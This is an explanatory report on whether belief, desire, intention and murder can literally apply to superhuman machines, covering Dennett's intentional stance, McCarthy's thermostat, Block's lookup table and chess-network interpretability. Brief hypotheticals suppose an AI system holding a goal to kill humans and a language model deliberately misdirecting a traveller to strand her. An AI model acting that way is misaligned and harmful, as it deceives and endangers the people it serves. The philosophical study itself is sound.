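# Whether belief, desire and murder are concepts that apply to superhuman machines

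## What is being asked, and the terms needed to ask it

People explain each other's actions by beliefs, desires and intentions, and they judge some killings to be murder. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether these concepts can literally apply to a machine, including one far more capable than people. Chess is a simple first case because the rules are fixed and nobody disputes how well the best programs play.

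In December 2017 Demis Hassabis, head of the AI company DeepMind, described to a conference the games of its chess program, AlphaZero. In one, it had sacrificed a bishop and its queen, the most valuable piece on the board, for a positional advantage that led to victory. MIT Technology Review's *Alpha Zero’s “Alien” Chess Shows the Power, and the Peculiarity, of AI* reported his remark that the program plays "in a third, almost alien, way", unlike a human or other programs. Even so, anyone who follows such a game soon describes the program as they would a person, saying that it gave up the queen because it *wants* to win and *believes* the attack will work. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler, who analysed thousands of the program's games, found in them a "very human sense of consistent purpose", as quoted in *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018).

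Such a description may report something real about the program, or it may only help a spectator predict the next move. It may also assign credit or blame. Whether a description is true, whether it helps with prediction, and whether it assigns blame are separate questions. For example, people can plan their evenings around the sun going down, even though the sun doesn't actually go down.

### Folk psychology and its parts

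Philosophers call the everyday practice of explaining and predicting behaviour by beliefs, desires and intentions *folk psychology*. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, Jay wants to avoid Sally and has just heard that she will be at tonight's party, so you predict that he will stay away. You can get this right without knowing anything about Jay's brain. Moral and legal practice relies on the same skill, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) points out.

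Philosophers disagree about what attributing beliefs and desires commits us to. On a "heavy-duty" reading, "Jay wants to avoid Sally" means that he has an inner state with that content, and that this state causes him to stay at home. A "light-duty" reading requires much less, perhaps only a pattern in what Jay does. The best-known version is Daniel Dennett's, which treats belief-talk as a strategy for predicting behaviour. The choice of reading rarely matters for Jay, since everyone grants that he has a mind, but it matters a great deal for AlphaZero. Its games clearly show the pattern, but people disagree about whether it has the inner state.

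Beliefs and desires are *propositional attitudes*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives their standard form as "S A that P", where S is a subject, A an attitude and P a proposition, which is roughly what a sentence expresses. If Ahmed hopes that there are intelligent beings around Alpha Centauri, then Ahmed is the subject, hoping is the attitude, and the proposition is that there are such beings there. The proposition is the attitude's *content*. Someone else might fear or doubt what Ahmed hopes.

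Anyone interpreting a machine's thoughts needs to know both their content and the machine's attitude toward that content, such as belief or desire. Suppose researchers find the concepts *kill* and *humans* active inside an AI system. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that the content could be either *kill humans* or *don't kill humans*. Even if the researchers knew the content, they would also need to know the attitude, because a system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has a war as its goal.

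In *Belief*, Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) briefly define belief as the attitude of regarding something as true. A person can believe something without thinking about it, as a sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France. Chalmers suggests that a neural network would hold such standing beliefs in its weights, the numbers set during training, and its active judgments in its activations, the numbers that change with each input. Belief also comes in degrees, called *credences*. Someone who thinks there is a one in four chance of rain has a credence of 0.25 that it will rain.

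*Desire* is harder to define, because a desire usually comes with so many other things. In the example that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), Nora desires tea. She tends to make herself a cup, feels an urge if she has to wait, finds the thought of tea pleasant, keeps thinking about it, and judges that tea would be a good idea. Theories of desire differ over which of these is essential, and on the most widely held theory it is the disposition to act. Nora has all of them, so she desires tea whichever theory is right. AlphaZero acts, in some sense, towards winning, but nothing in it obviously corresponds to finding the thought of winning pleasant.

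Philosophers often separate belief from desire by *direction of fit*. A belief is supposed to match the world, while a desire is satisfied when the world comes to match it. If a chess program's record of the board has a rook on the wrong square, the record is wrong. If the opposing king escapes, any desire the program had for checkmate is unsatisfied but not mistaken.

An *intention* involves a commitment that a desire lacks. A person can want to do something more than anything else and still not have decided to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes intending to do something later, doing one thing with the intention of bringing about another, and doing something intentionally. One of these can occur without another. For example, a worker whose job is to pump water into a house keeps pumping after he realises the water is poisoned. On this account,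 he poisons the household intentionally, although he neither intended nor desired the harm.

### Reasons and mechanisms

A man gets up and walks to the fridge. When asked why, he says that he is thirsty and that there is a drink in the fridge. He has cited a desire and a belief that together make sense of the walk. A physiologist could explain the same walk by nerve signals and muscles without mentioning the drink.

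AlphaZero's queen sacrifice can also be explained in both ways. The explanation by reasons is that it wanted to win and believed that the attack would work. The explanation by mechanism, as Silver and colleagues give it, makes no reference to wanting. It starts with an untrained neural network, a web of simple numerical units joined by weights. The network played millions of games against itself, at first at random, and after wins, losses and draws the training procedure adjusted the weights to make advantageous moves more likely. In a match, the trained network guides a search through some 60,000 positions a second, and the search selects the move.

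Whether the two explanations compete depends on whether a person's reason for acting is also a cause of the action. Causalists, who mostly follow Donald Davidson, hold that it is. If they are right, an explanation by reasons depends on what happens inside the machine, and examining its workings could in principle refute the explanation. Anti-causalists, influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein and Elizabeth Anscombe, hold that giving a reason makes sense of an action or justifies it, without making a claim about causes. On their view, the inner workings are much less relevant. The causal view was dominant at the start of this century.

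Studies of the internals of chess networks have produced suggestive results that are hard to put into folk-psychological terms. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reports on a network called Leela. A *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read information off a network's activations, could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy on a set of puzzles. Activations on the square where that later move would land were also unusually important for Leela's output, so Leela seems to use the information. This is good evidence about content but weaker evidence about attitude, because the probe would be equally accurate whether the network was expecting the later move, planning it, or merely supposing it for the sake of the calculation.

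*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) follows the probability of each candidate move through the successive layers of a chess network, in a puzzle where giving up the queen forces checkmate in two moves. The queen sacrifice was the most probable move from layer 8 through layer 13, where it reached about 57%, but in the final layer a safer pawn move narrowly overtook it. We might say that a human player who did this saw the winning move and lost her nerve, but we could judge that from her face, how she used her clock and her own account. For the network, knowing the probabilities at every layer does not settle whether it believed the sacrifice would win, though this is a single puzzle and the final margin was small.

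### What "superhuman" means

In this report, a *superhuman system* is a machine that outperforms the best humans, either in one domain or in nearly all of them. Machines already outperform the best humans at chess. *Scientific American* noted that the chess program Stockfish was nearly impossible for a human to beat, and AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games against Stockfish, lost six and drew the rest. The comparison is harder in mathematics. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) reports that leading AI systems have matched or exceeded human performance on benchmarks of advanced mathematics, but a benchmark covers only part of what mathematicians do.

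General superintelligence is a far stronger idea. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's standard definition, reproduced in *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in almost every area, from social skills and wisdom to creative work in science. No present system fits that description. Bostrom leaves open what such an intellect is made of and whether it is conscious. His definition concerns how well a system performs, so a machine could meet it without settling the dispute over whether it has beliefs and desires.

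Breadth also matters because a machine can't intend to kill someone unless it can represent people. A chess program could play perfectly and still not intend anyone's death, because any beliefs it has are about pieces and squares. Language models, however, process and produce text about people, which is why so much of the current argument is about them.

A *language model* is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁), the probability of each possible next *token* (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it. It writes by repeatedly adding a likely token. Millière and Buckner describe two stages of training. In *pretraining*, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make it better at predicting the next token across a huge body of text and code, often trillions of words. The resulting model continues text plausibly but does not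 reliably follow instructions. In *posttraining*, developers train it further on sample conversations, and then on responses that people have ranked, to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Developers also train the most advanced models to write out intermediate steps before answering, and connect many of them to tools and databases so that they can carry out tasks. Millière and Buckner warn against inferring from the pretraining objective that such a system only predicts tokens, because the objective does not fully describe what the trained network does.

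### Four ways a word can fail to apply

Someone who denies that a machine believes anything may mean one of four things, and each calls for a different reply.

The statement may be *false*. "The program believes that its queen is safe" is false if the program has beliefs but not this one, or if it lacks something that belief requires. In either case, the statement might be true of a different machine. Eliminativists such as Paul Churchland go further. They hold that folk psychology is a mistaken theory and that the concept of belief will be discarded, as was phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. If they are right, the statement is false because nothing has beliefs, including people.

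Applying these concepts to a machine may be a *category mistake*, like saying "The number two is blue". Gilbert Ryle coined the term, but philosophers have not agreed on a definition and recognise category mistakes by their peculiar oddness. Denying one tends to sound odd too, as in "The number two isn't blue". Ryle thought such sentences were meaningless. W. V. Quine thought they were false, and attributed the rival view to "a spontaneous revulsion against silly sentences". Millière and Buckner describe the charge of category error as the default sceptical view of belief and desire in language models. If the charge is right, more capable models will not have beliefs or desires either, just as larger numbers are no closer to having a colour. But oddness can also depend on what speakers assume. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes*, "The priest is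 pregnant" sounds odd only to people who assume that all priests are men. So the sceptic needs more evidence than how odd a sentence sounds. The defender also needs more than how natural it sounds, since people readily say that the sun goes down, which is not literally true.

A third possibility is that there is *no fact either way*. Two commentators might predict a chess program's moves equally well, one by assuming it believes the sacrifice wins and the other by assuming it likes open positions, and there might be no further fact that makes either of them right. More data would not settle such a case. Davidson and Dennett both accept that this can happen with human beings.

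Finally, the word may apply only *with a changed meaning*. A thermostat "aims" at 70 degrees in a sense of "aims" that does not require a mind. Chalmers recommends a change of this kind. His "generalized propositional attitudes" cover models and goals in systems that may have no minds, so that researchers can work on explaining AI without first settling whether it thinks. But conclusions that followed from the old meaning, such as that it can make sense to resent something for its aims, may not follow from the new one.

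### Why the three words need separate tests

Belief is cognitive and concerns how things are, while desire is motivational and concerns how things are to be. Murder is a moral and legal concept that requires both cognitive and motivational elements and more, including what criminal law calls *mens rea*, the guilty state of mind that must accompany the act.

Animals show that the concepts of belief and desire can apply where the concept of murder does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts fire, which is active without acting, with a cat that stalks a bird, and distinguishes both from what human beings do intentionally. A fire can kill a person, but no one thinks it wanted to. The cat very plausibly wants the bird and believes that the bird is behind the hedge. We do not call it murder when the cat kills the bird, but that does not make it less plausible that the cat has beliefs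 and desires.

A machine could be in the same position as the cat, the fire or us. The answer could also differ for each word. A machine might, for instance, have beliefs in the ordinary sense but desires only in a revised sense. A machine with no beliefs or desires could not commit murder in the ordinary sense, but showing that a machine cannot commit murder would not settle whether it has beliefs or desires.

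## The intentional stance and how it treats machines

Daniel Dennett based his account of belief on prediction. A spectator at a chess match can often predict a program's next move by asking what a player who wanted to win would do. Dennett came to hold that if such predictions succeed reliably and in enough cases, the program has beliefs and desires, whether or not anyone has found them inside it.

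### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) described three ways a person playing against a computer can try to predict its replies. He called these ways stances.

In the *physical stance*, the player predicts what the machine will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. In principle, she could trace the electrical effects of her move through every circuit until the machine printed its answer. There are too many variables to do this in practice, but the physical stance is the right one when something has broken. If the computer isn't plugged in, knowing chess won't help her predict what it does.

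When she takes the *design stance*, she ignores the physics and assumes the machine works as its makers intended. With a copy of the program, she could find its move by following the instructions by hand. She could do this at several levels of detail, from transistors and switches up to the routines that propose moves and test their consequences. People take the design stance towards alarm clocks all the time, expecting them to ring at the set hour without knowing whether they run on springs or batteries.

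The *intentional stance* is for cases where even the design is too complicated to follow. Dennett (1981) gave the steps in *True Believers*. You decide to treat the object as a rational agent. You work out which beliefs, and then which desires, it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. Finally, you predict that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs.

As a rule, the predictor assumes that the system believes what it ought to believe, which is every truth that bears on its interests and that its experience has made available to it. For people, the basic desires are things such as survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. False beliefs and strange desires are possible, but each needs a special explanation. For instance, someone may believe a falsehood because he rightly believes that Jones told him so and that Jones is usually no fool.

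In chess, the computer's main goal is checkmate, with lesser goals such as winning pieces. The rules are its constraints, and its information includes where every piece stands. Suppose a player leaves her knight undefended, but the computer would lose a rook a few moves after taking it. She predicts that the computer will leave the knight alone, because it "knows" about the rook and "wants" to keep it. Her prediction might also depend on whether the computer has information about her, such as that she can't see four moves ahead. Often she can't narrow her prediction to a single move, but Dennett pointed out that perhaps only half a dozen of the many legal moves in a typical position have any merit, so she can rule out most of the rest.

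By 1971 the best chess programs were already too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance, which left opponents with little else to go on. (The method gets shakier when the machine is the better player, since the predictor may fail to find the best move herself.)

At this stage, Dennett defined an *intentional system* only as one whose behaviour people could explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He expressly did not say that such a system really has them. He also thought the predictions would be the same whether the player spoke of the computer's beliefs and desires or of its information and goals. But he warned that "information", used in this way, is just as much a mental word. A sheikh who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and reads no English has its information on his shelves, but that does not help anyone predict what he will do. The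 computer has to possess its information in a stronger sense, much closer to believing it.

A prediction of this kind also assumes rationality without explaining it. Dennett was confident that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians for seven times five, more than nine hundred would say thirty-five. He would have expected the same of any Martians he could converse with, so we can't learn how a human brain multiplies from the prediction's success. He called assuming rationality in this way taking out a loan of intelligence, because a theorist must eventually explain the rationality by describing a mechanism. For AlphaZero, the account of its training, network and search is at least part of that explanation.

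### A thermostat with three beliefs

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) applied the same kind of description to a much simpler device, a thermostat. It turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the set temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves it alone. McCarthy ascribed three possible beliefs to the thermostat: that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK. He also ascribed one goal to it, that the room should be OK. Anyone can derive what the thermostat will do from these beliefs and this goal. For example, if it believes that the room is too cold, it will signal to the furnace.

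McCarthy was careful to ascribe nothing more to the thermostat. On his account, it has no opinion about the weather, who won the battle of Waterloo, or even whether the heat is on, and it has no beliefs about its own beliefs. He admitted that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it. He chose the example because it is simple enough to show exactly what the ascription involves, and partly to provoke people who thought such talk was sloppy.

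In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), the philosopher John Searle calls McCarthy's view his all-time favourite exaggerated claim about the digital computer and says he admires McCarthy's courage.

The vocabulary of belief can be useful even for machines as simple as thermostats. When the upstairs of McCarthy's house became too hot, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken. Another controller had "tried" to shut off the water but couldn't because a valve had stuck. Thinking in terms of beliefs and attempts let him list possible faults without knowing how each part worked.

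### From a useful method to a theory of belief

In 1981 Dennett went much further, proposing that any system whose behaviour the intentional strategy reliably and extensively predicts is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". The strategy works on people, mice, birds and even clams, which stay shut while they "believe" that there is danger about. It works a little on apple trees, and an electrician had once explained to Dennett how to protect a water pump by giving lightning a path to the ground that it would "prefer". Dennett thought that any attempt to separate the things on this list that really have beliefs from those that it is merely handy to describe in this way would never end, or would end only by decree.

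It follows that a system believes its queen is safe if it is an intentional system and this belief appears in the most predictive interpretation of it. This is a form of *interpretationism*, the view that to have a belief is to be well interpreted as having it. On this view, it is a mistake to ask whether a system that has been successfully interpreted as having certain beliefs also has them.

One objection is that the intentional stance makes belief depend on the observer. An amateur may need to think of a computer as wanting things, while a more skilled engineer can do without. Dennett replied that people are free to take the stance or not, but that whether it would succeed is an objective matter. His example was the lectern he was speaking from. Someone could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and correctly predict that it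 won't move. But that person already knew it wouldn't move, and chose the belief and desire to fit. The stance yields many new predictions about a chess computer but none about the lectern.

Dennett thought that ties between rival interpretations would hardly ever matter for anything as complex as a person. McCarthy compared interpretation to codebreaking, where someone who makes sense of a long coded message has almost certainly found the right solution, because a second, unrelated solution almost never turns up except for very short messages. In a letter to Dennett, McCarthy (1986) added that machines open to more than one such interpretation are rare and arise only where the problem has some symmetry. This is a reason to expect the interpretation of a complex machine to be less arbitrary than that of a thermostat.

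### Martians who see only particles

Robert Nozick objected to Dennett by imagining Martians far more intelligent than we are, who understand us as completely as engineers understand thermostats. They know the position of every particle and calculate everything we will do from physics alone. They can predict the closing Dow Jones average days ahead without thinking of anybody as a buyer or a seller. If engineers may say that a thermostat has no real beliefs because they don't need to mention any, the Martians may apparently say the same about us.

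Here the superior mind is doing the interpreting, and human beings are the ones whose beliefs are in doubt.

Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something real. In his example, they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and they predict every movement of his fingers on the dial and every vibration of his vocal cords. But he or another broker could have placed the same order with countless other movements, with the same effect on the market. Each of these events would be an order for 500 shares. A Martian who tracks only particles can't express this, and so can't see why so many physically different events would lead to the same result.

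Dennett also imagined a prediction contest between a Martian and a human, who both watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. Her husband is coming home within the hour and bringing his boss to dinner, and she asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop outside and that two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only by calculating every turn and near-collision on the way. The human's success would look like magic to the Martian, because the human used only one half of a telephone call.

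Dennett noticed a flaw in his own story, because a Martian who enters a contest already treats his opponent as something that makes predictions and wants to win. He used this to argue that beings who observe, predict and communicate can't avoid viewing themselves as intentional systems, so they must have the concept even if they fail to apply it to us.

McCarthy had a different reason for thinking that even a very knowledgeable being would need the concept of belief. He imagined robots inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. The robots could know the whole physics of their world and its starting state, but they couldn't use this knowledge to predict one another, because their simulations would always run slower than the world. There could be no general shortcut either, since a robot that had one could predict its own next move and then do something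 else. McCarthy concluded, without proof, that a successful robot would have to ascribe beliefs and purposes to the others. Nozick's Martians didn't face this difficulty because he gave them unlimited powers of calculation. A real superhuman machine would be more like the robots, since it would share a world with the agents it had to predict.

Dennett's reply establishes that exact physical prediction is compatible with having beliefs. If we keep our beliefs when the Martians calculate our movements, a machine doesn't lose any beliefs it has merely because engineers can calculate its outputs. It is less clear that the reply establishes that the pattern in our behaviour *is* belief. Dennett distinguished two empirical claims. He thought it beyond serious doubt that there is a real pattern in what people do. He thought it plausible but unproved that a matching pattern in the brain, with a separate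 internal state for each belief, produces that behaviour. *Representationalism*, the view that having a belief requires an internal state that carries its content and plays a certain role, depends on something like the second claim. A representationalist can therefore agree with everything Dennett says about the stockbroker and still want to examine a machine's internal states before deciding whether it has beliefs.

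### Does the thermostat really count?

Many people will reject any theory on which a thermostat believes that the room is cold. Dennett was willing to call it an intentional system, but only a degenerate one, and he doubted that its beliefs are even about the cold. Nothing about its organisation ties it to temperature, since the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to a different sensor.

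Dennett then imagined improving the thermostat by giving it an eye that can spot shivering people, an ear so that people can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to infer that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It could also choose its fuel and buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition makes the device harder to use for another job without rebuilding it, and so narrows down what its states could be about. Eventually only one interpretation is workable, and Dennett was happy to say that such a machine has beliefs about heat and about the particular room it is in. He saw no sharp line between thermostats and people, only very large differences of degree. He answered the complaint that his criterion ignores what is inside a believer by arguing that anything that behaves in such a versatile way must have a complex internal organisation.

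McCarthy (1979), in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers*, compared the thermostat to the number 1. Starting the numbers at 2 would make the theory of numbers worse, though it might tempt someone trying to convince sceptics that numbers are useful. He also didn't think complexity was all that mattered. A car is more complex than a thermostat, but it is hard to find any beliefs or goals to ascribe to it.

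Jonathan Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, thought that Dennett should stop attributing beliefs to the thermostat. He proposed a *unity condition*, under which we may explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only when this brings together episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. If a sea creature waves its tentacles and draws them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical, the chemical explains every case, and a desire for food adds nothing. Another animal might get food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells. If its movements have in common only that each is likely to bring it food, then a desire for food explains them all, which no single stimulus could do.

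A simple thermostat fails this condition, because one kind of input always leads to one kind of output. A strong chess program seems to meet it. The program may give up a queen in one position and advance a pawn in another, and it is natural to group these moves as ways of trying to win. Bennett's condition treats animals and artefacts alike, so it excludes the thermostat without prejudging more capable machines. Dennett can easily accept it, as he already relied on much the same idea against the Martians.

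### Mistakes in reasoning

The intentional stance starts by assuming that the system is rational, but people often reason badly. Stephen Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, argued that this is a devastating problem. An ideally rational agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs and never contradicts itself. If belief is whatever such an agent has, then our everyday explanations of mistakes make no sense. We could not sensibly say that an astronaut sent his craft into a spin because he got a sum wrong, or because he forgot about an asteroid he could see through the window.

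One way to defend Dennett is to say that talk of beliefs no longer applies when someone is irrational, and that we then use the design stance instead, as we may do with the insane. Stich thought this was plainly false of ordinary errors. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little in change, Stich doesn't conclude that the boy thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents, or that the boy is a cheat. He assumes that the boy isn't yet good at sums, which still explains the mistake in terms of what the boy believes and wants.

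Blame can depend on the same point. In another of Stich's examples, Oscar is an engineer who has to halt any operation at a factory that might cause an explosion. He fails to halt one, and there is an explosion. His data logically implied an equation that any competent safety engineer would recognise as a danger sign, but nobody could have known this until a mathematician proved a new theorem six months later. An ideally rational Oscar would have believed the equation and been at fault, but the real Oscar has a perfectly good excuse because he didn't believe it.

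A softer defence lets the predictor choose among a range of imperfect stances, each with its own limits on memory or reasoning, and use whichever best predicts the system. Dennett had said that the predictor starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downward as circumstances require. But he was uneasy about writing the errors into the theory. In a passage that Stich quotes, he compared it to adding a rule to chess that permits a certain number of illegal moves. McCarthy was less worried, and pointed out that we can often predict human malfunctions from a false belief, or from the stubborn pursuit of a subgoal that conflicts with the main goal, without giving up mental terms.

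The softer defence is better, but it doesn't explain why systems should be even roughly rational. For living things, Dennett's answer was natural selection, which he thought would favour true beliefs. Stich replied that selection favours useful beliefs, which can be false. An animal that falls ill once after eating something may do well to treat all similar food as poisonous, even though most of it is safe. The same doubt applies to a trained machine, since training strengthens whatever earns a good score. In notes on Dennett's first paper, McCarthy thought one could even imagine ascribing beliefs to a system when almost all of them were false.

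Stich thought that we measure others against ourselves, not against an ideal. We can easily describe mistakes that we can imagine making, but we struggle to make sense of someone who reasons very differently from us. A machine that reasoned far better than we do would be closer to Dennett's ideal, so on his view the concept of belief should fit it better than it fits us. But on Stich's view, the concept would fit the machine less well the more its reasoning differed from ours, however good that reasoning was.

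### A machine that looks up its answers

Dennett allowed that two systems could share all their beliefs yet work differently inside. In an example that Stich recounts, one robot runs the same program as a woman called Mary, while another produces the same actions by a different computational strategy. We can predict either robot's actions equally well by ascribing Mary's beliefs to it, so for Dennett the difference in their programs doesn't affect whether they share her beliefs.

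In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block defended *psychologism*, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. His main example was a machine that holds a typed conversation of limited length, say an hour. Its programmers write in advance one sensible reply to every opening remark that a judge could type in that time. They then do the same for everything the judge could type next, and so on until they have covered the full hour of conversation. During the conversation, the machine only looks up the judge's words in this enormous table and prints the stored reply. It would talk as well as an intelligent person, yet it seems to have no more intelligence than a jukebox.

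Block was writing about intelligence, but his example of a machine that replies from a lookup table also raises a problem for Dennett's theory of belief. A judge could predict the machine's replies by supposing that it believes Paris is in France and wants to be polite. If believing is nothing more than being predictable in this way, the lookup table believes that Paris is in France.

The best reply available to Dennett is that no such machine could exist. Suppose the judge had only a hundred possible remarks at each of sixty turns. The table would need 100⁶⁰, or 10¹²⁰, replies for the last turn alone, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Dennett didn't discuss Block in his 1981 paper, but he stressed that small increases in what a system can do tend to multiply the complexity of its design. Because the brain is finite, compact and fast, he inferred that it must use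 some economical system of representation. By the same reasoning, any real machine that talks as well as a person must use a much cleverer method than looking up answers. That includes language models, which have far too few weights to store a reply to every possible conversation.

This protects the stance as a practical guide to real machines, but not fully as the strong claim. Dennett was defining what it is to be a believer, and a counterexample can refute a definition even if it could never be built. Anyone who agrees that the table would believe nothing has accepted that internal processing matters to belief, even if in practice we can always infer the right sort of processing from good enough behaviour.

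Stich found a similar difficulty in one of Dennett's own remarks. Dennett had conceded that discovering some "people" were organic puppets remotely controlled by Martians would upset our view of them as believers and moral agents. But the puppets' behaviour would be just as predictable from the intentional stance as before. If the discovery should change our minds, then we mean more by belief than predictability, at least where moral responsibility is at stake.

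### Weaker claims for the stance

Several writers have kept Dennett's method but made weaker claims for it. McCarthy distinguished between legitimate and useful ascriptions of belief to machines. An ascription is *legitimate* when it expresses the same information about a machine that it would about a person. It is *useful* when it helps us understand the machine's structure or behaviour, or repair or improve it. He thought that ascribing beliefs to a simple thermostat was legitimate but only modestly useful, although it might help someone repair one. Ascription is most useful for systems whose structure we know very incompletely.

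Ascribing beliefs to a program can be useful even when we have its complete listing. We may be unable to observe its current state, and a simulation might run a billion times too slowly. A statement about its beliefs may also cover more cases than any number of simulations could.

McCarthy also gave a test for judging a set of ascriptions. Let B(s, p) mean that the machine believes the sentence p when it is in state s. B can be defined in many ways for a given machine, and he proposed judging each definition as a whole. Under a good definition, the machine believes the obvious consequences of its beliefs, changes its beliefs sensibly as new observations come in, and does what it believes will achieve its goals. Its beliefs are also as consistent as possible. If two definitions explain the same behaviour, the one with fewer beliefs is better, so stones, which don't do anything, have no beliefs.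 A machine counts as believing p when it does so under every reasonably good definition of B.

He didn't expect the test to give a sharp answer in every case, because he thought that mental terms have meaning only within *approximate theories*. He gave the example of two ski instructors who disagree about why a pupil fell. One says that the pupil wouldn't have fallen if he had bent his knees, and the other blames the way he placed his weight. They watch a film of the fall and agree that the first was right. They can agree because they share a rough theory of skiing, in which it makes sense to change the knees and leave everything else alone. Neither has to say how every particle would have differed. The claim that a machine would have acted otherwise if it had intended to works in the same way. If a critic demands a definition of intention that covers every possible physical state of a machine,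 the concept may seem to vanish, but the concept of a skiing error would seem to vanish under the same demand.

The drawback of this defence is that the terms may give no clear answer outside the conditions the theory was made for. In later notes, McCarthy (1988) compared an intentional system to an electronic memory component whose manufacturer guarantees its behaviour only for certain inputs. Anyone who wants to predict the component's behaviour for other inputs has to work from its physics.

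The same notes criticise Dennett for emphasising prediction so heavily. An astronomer could predict the paths of the planets perfectly and still know nothing about the conservation of energy. Similarly, a theory of someone's beliefs should not only predict what he will say next but also support general claims, such as that no argument would convince him that 2 + 2 = 5.

The philosopher Christian List also makes explanation central, but he treats its success as evidence. On his reading, if our best explanation of a system treats it as an agent with beliefs and goals, that is evidence that it is one, but it isn't what being an agent consists in. Similarly, a fever is evidence of an infection, but a patient can have a fever without one. Block's table is then no longer a counterexample, because its conversation would be strong evidence of a mind, but opening the machine would provide stronger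 evidence against one.

David Chalmers introduces terms that leave open whether machines really have beliefs and desires. A system has a *quasi-belief* that it is raining if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something that believes it is raining, and *quasi-desires* work in the same way. Statements about quasi-beliefs are literally true or false, because they are about how well an interpretation fits. This distinguishes them from as-if descriptions, which are convenient ways of talking and not meant literally. An interpretationist will say that quasi-beliefs of the right sort are beliefs, while a representationalist will want to know more about how the machine works inside before agreeing. Both can accept that a language model and Block's table have quasi-beliefs, and Block can still deny that the table believes anything.

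## Belief: what it takes, and whether machines meet the conditions

Suppose a traveller in London asks a language model where Paris is and then tells it to arrange a trip there. The model writes that Paris is in France and books a seat on a train to the Gare du Nord. It is natural to say that the model believes Paris is in France. It holds the information, has written the sentence, and would give "France" a high probability as the next word after "Paris is in". Philosophers disagree about what more belief requires.

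### The job that a belief does

If believing something means regarding it as true, we still need to know what regarding something as true amounts to in a machine. *Functionalists* answer by describing the typical causes and effects of beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four causal relations that they often treat as characteristic of belief. Beliefs arise from other beliefs by reasoning. A woman who believes that Paris is in France and learns that the Louvre is in Paris will normally come to believe that the Louvre is in France. Beliefs also arise from perception, as when she looks at a red shirt in good light and comes to believe that it is red. They combine with desires to produce intentions, so if she wants to see the Louvre and believes that a train will take her there, she will normally intend to take the train. Finally, she will normally say what she believes when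 she has no reason to hide it.

For a representationalist such as Jerry Fodor, a stored representation counts as a belief only if it is available for reasoning and for working out how to get what one wants. A printed atlas contains the information that Paris is in France, but it doesn't infer anything or plan any journeys. Not every belief has to be stored separately. You believe that there are fewer than ten planets, fewer than eleven and so on, but you can't have stored all of these individually. Many representationalists call these *implicit* beliefs, meaning that a person can quickly derive them from something she does store.

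What people say also doesn't always match what they believe. A Muscovite in 1937 who believed that Stalin's purges were wrong had good reason not to say so, and liars say things they don't believe. So what a model writes is evidence about its beliefs, if it has any, but isn't itself a belief.

Belief also differs from a high degree of confidence. Someone with one ticket in a large, fair lottery might be 99.99% confident that she will lose and still not believe it, because she regards the draw as open. Yet she may believe that her son is at school, although she is less confident of that. The probability that a language model gives to its next word differs from both belief and confidence. After "the moon is made of green", the next word is very likely to be "cheese", but that probability isn't a credence that the moon is made of cheese.

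### One machine, three theories

On a traditional *dispositional* theory, to believe that Paris is in France is to be disposed to act as though it is. A believer will tend to agree when someone says so, show surprise at evidence against it, accept what follows from it, and rely on it in her plans. A machine has the belief if it reliably does these things. For example, it should remind a foreign traveller to Paris to take her passport, and it should question a map that puts Paris in Belgium. Its internal workings matter only as the cause of this behaviour.

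The standard objection to dispositionalism is that no belief always produces the same behaviour. A man who believes it is raining will take an umbrella only if he wants to stay dry and believes that umbrellas work. Likewise, a model that believed Paris was in France might still send a traveller bound for Paris to Brussels if it wanted to strand her. Many dispositionalists now include other beliefs and desires in the definition, and some add private reactions, such as feeling surprise as well as showing it. If private reactions are included, whether the model has beliefs may depend on whether it feels anything.

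An *interpretationist* assesses all of a model's beliefs and desires together. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who defined belief and desire in terms of each other. On his account, someone who desires a thing tends to do what would bring it about if her beliefs were true. Someone who believes a thing tends to do what would satisfy her desires if that belief and her others were true. For example, booking the train would satisfy a desire to get the traveller to Paris if Paris is in France. But a single booking fits many combinations of beliefs and desires, so an interpretationist needs to see the model pursue different goals in different situations.

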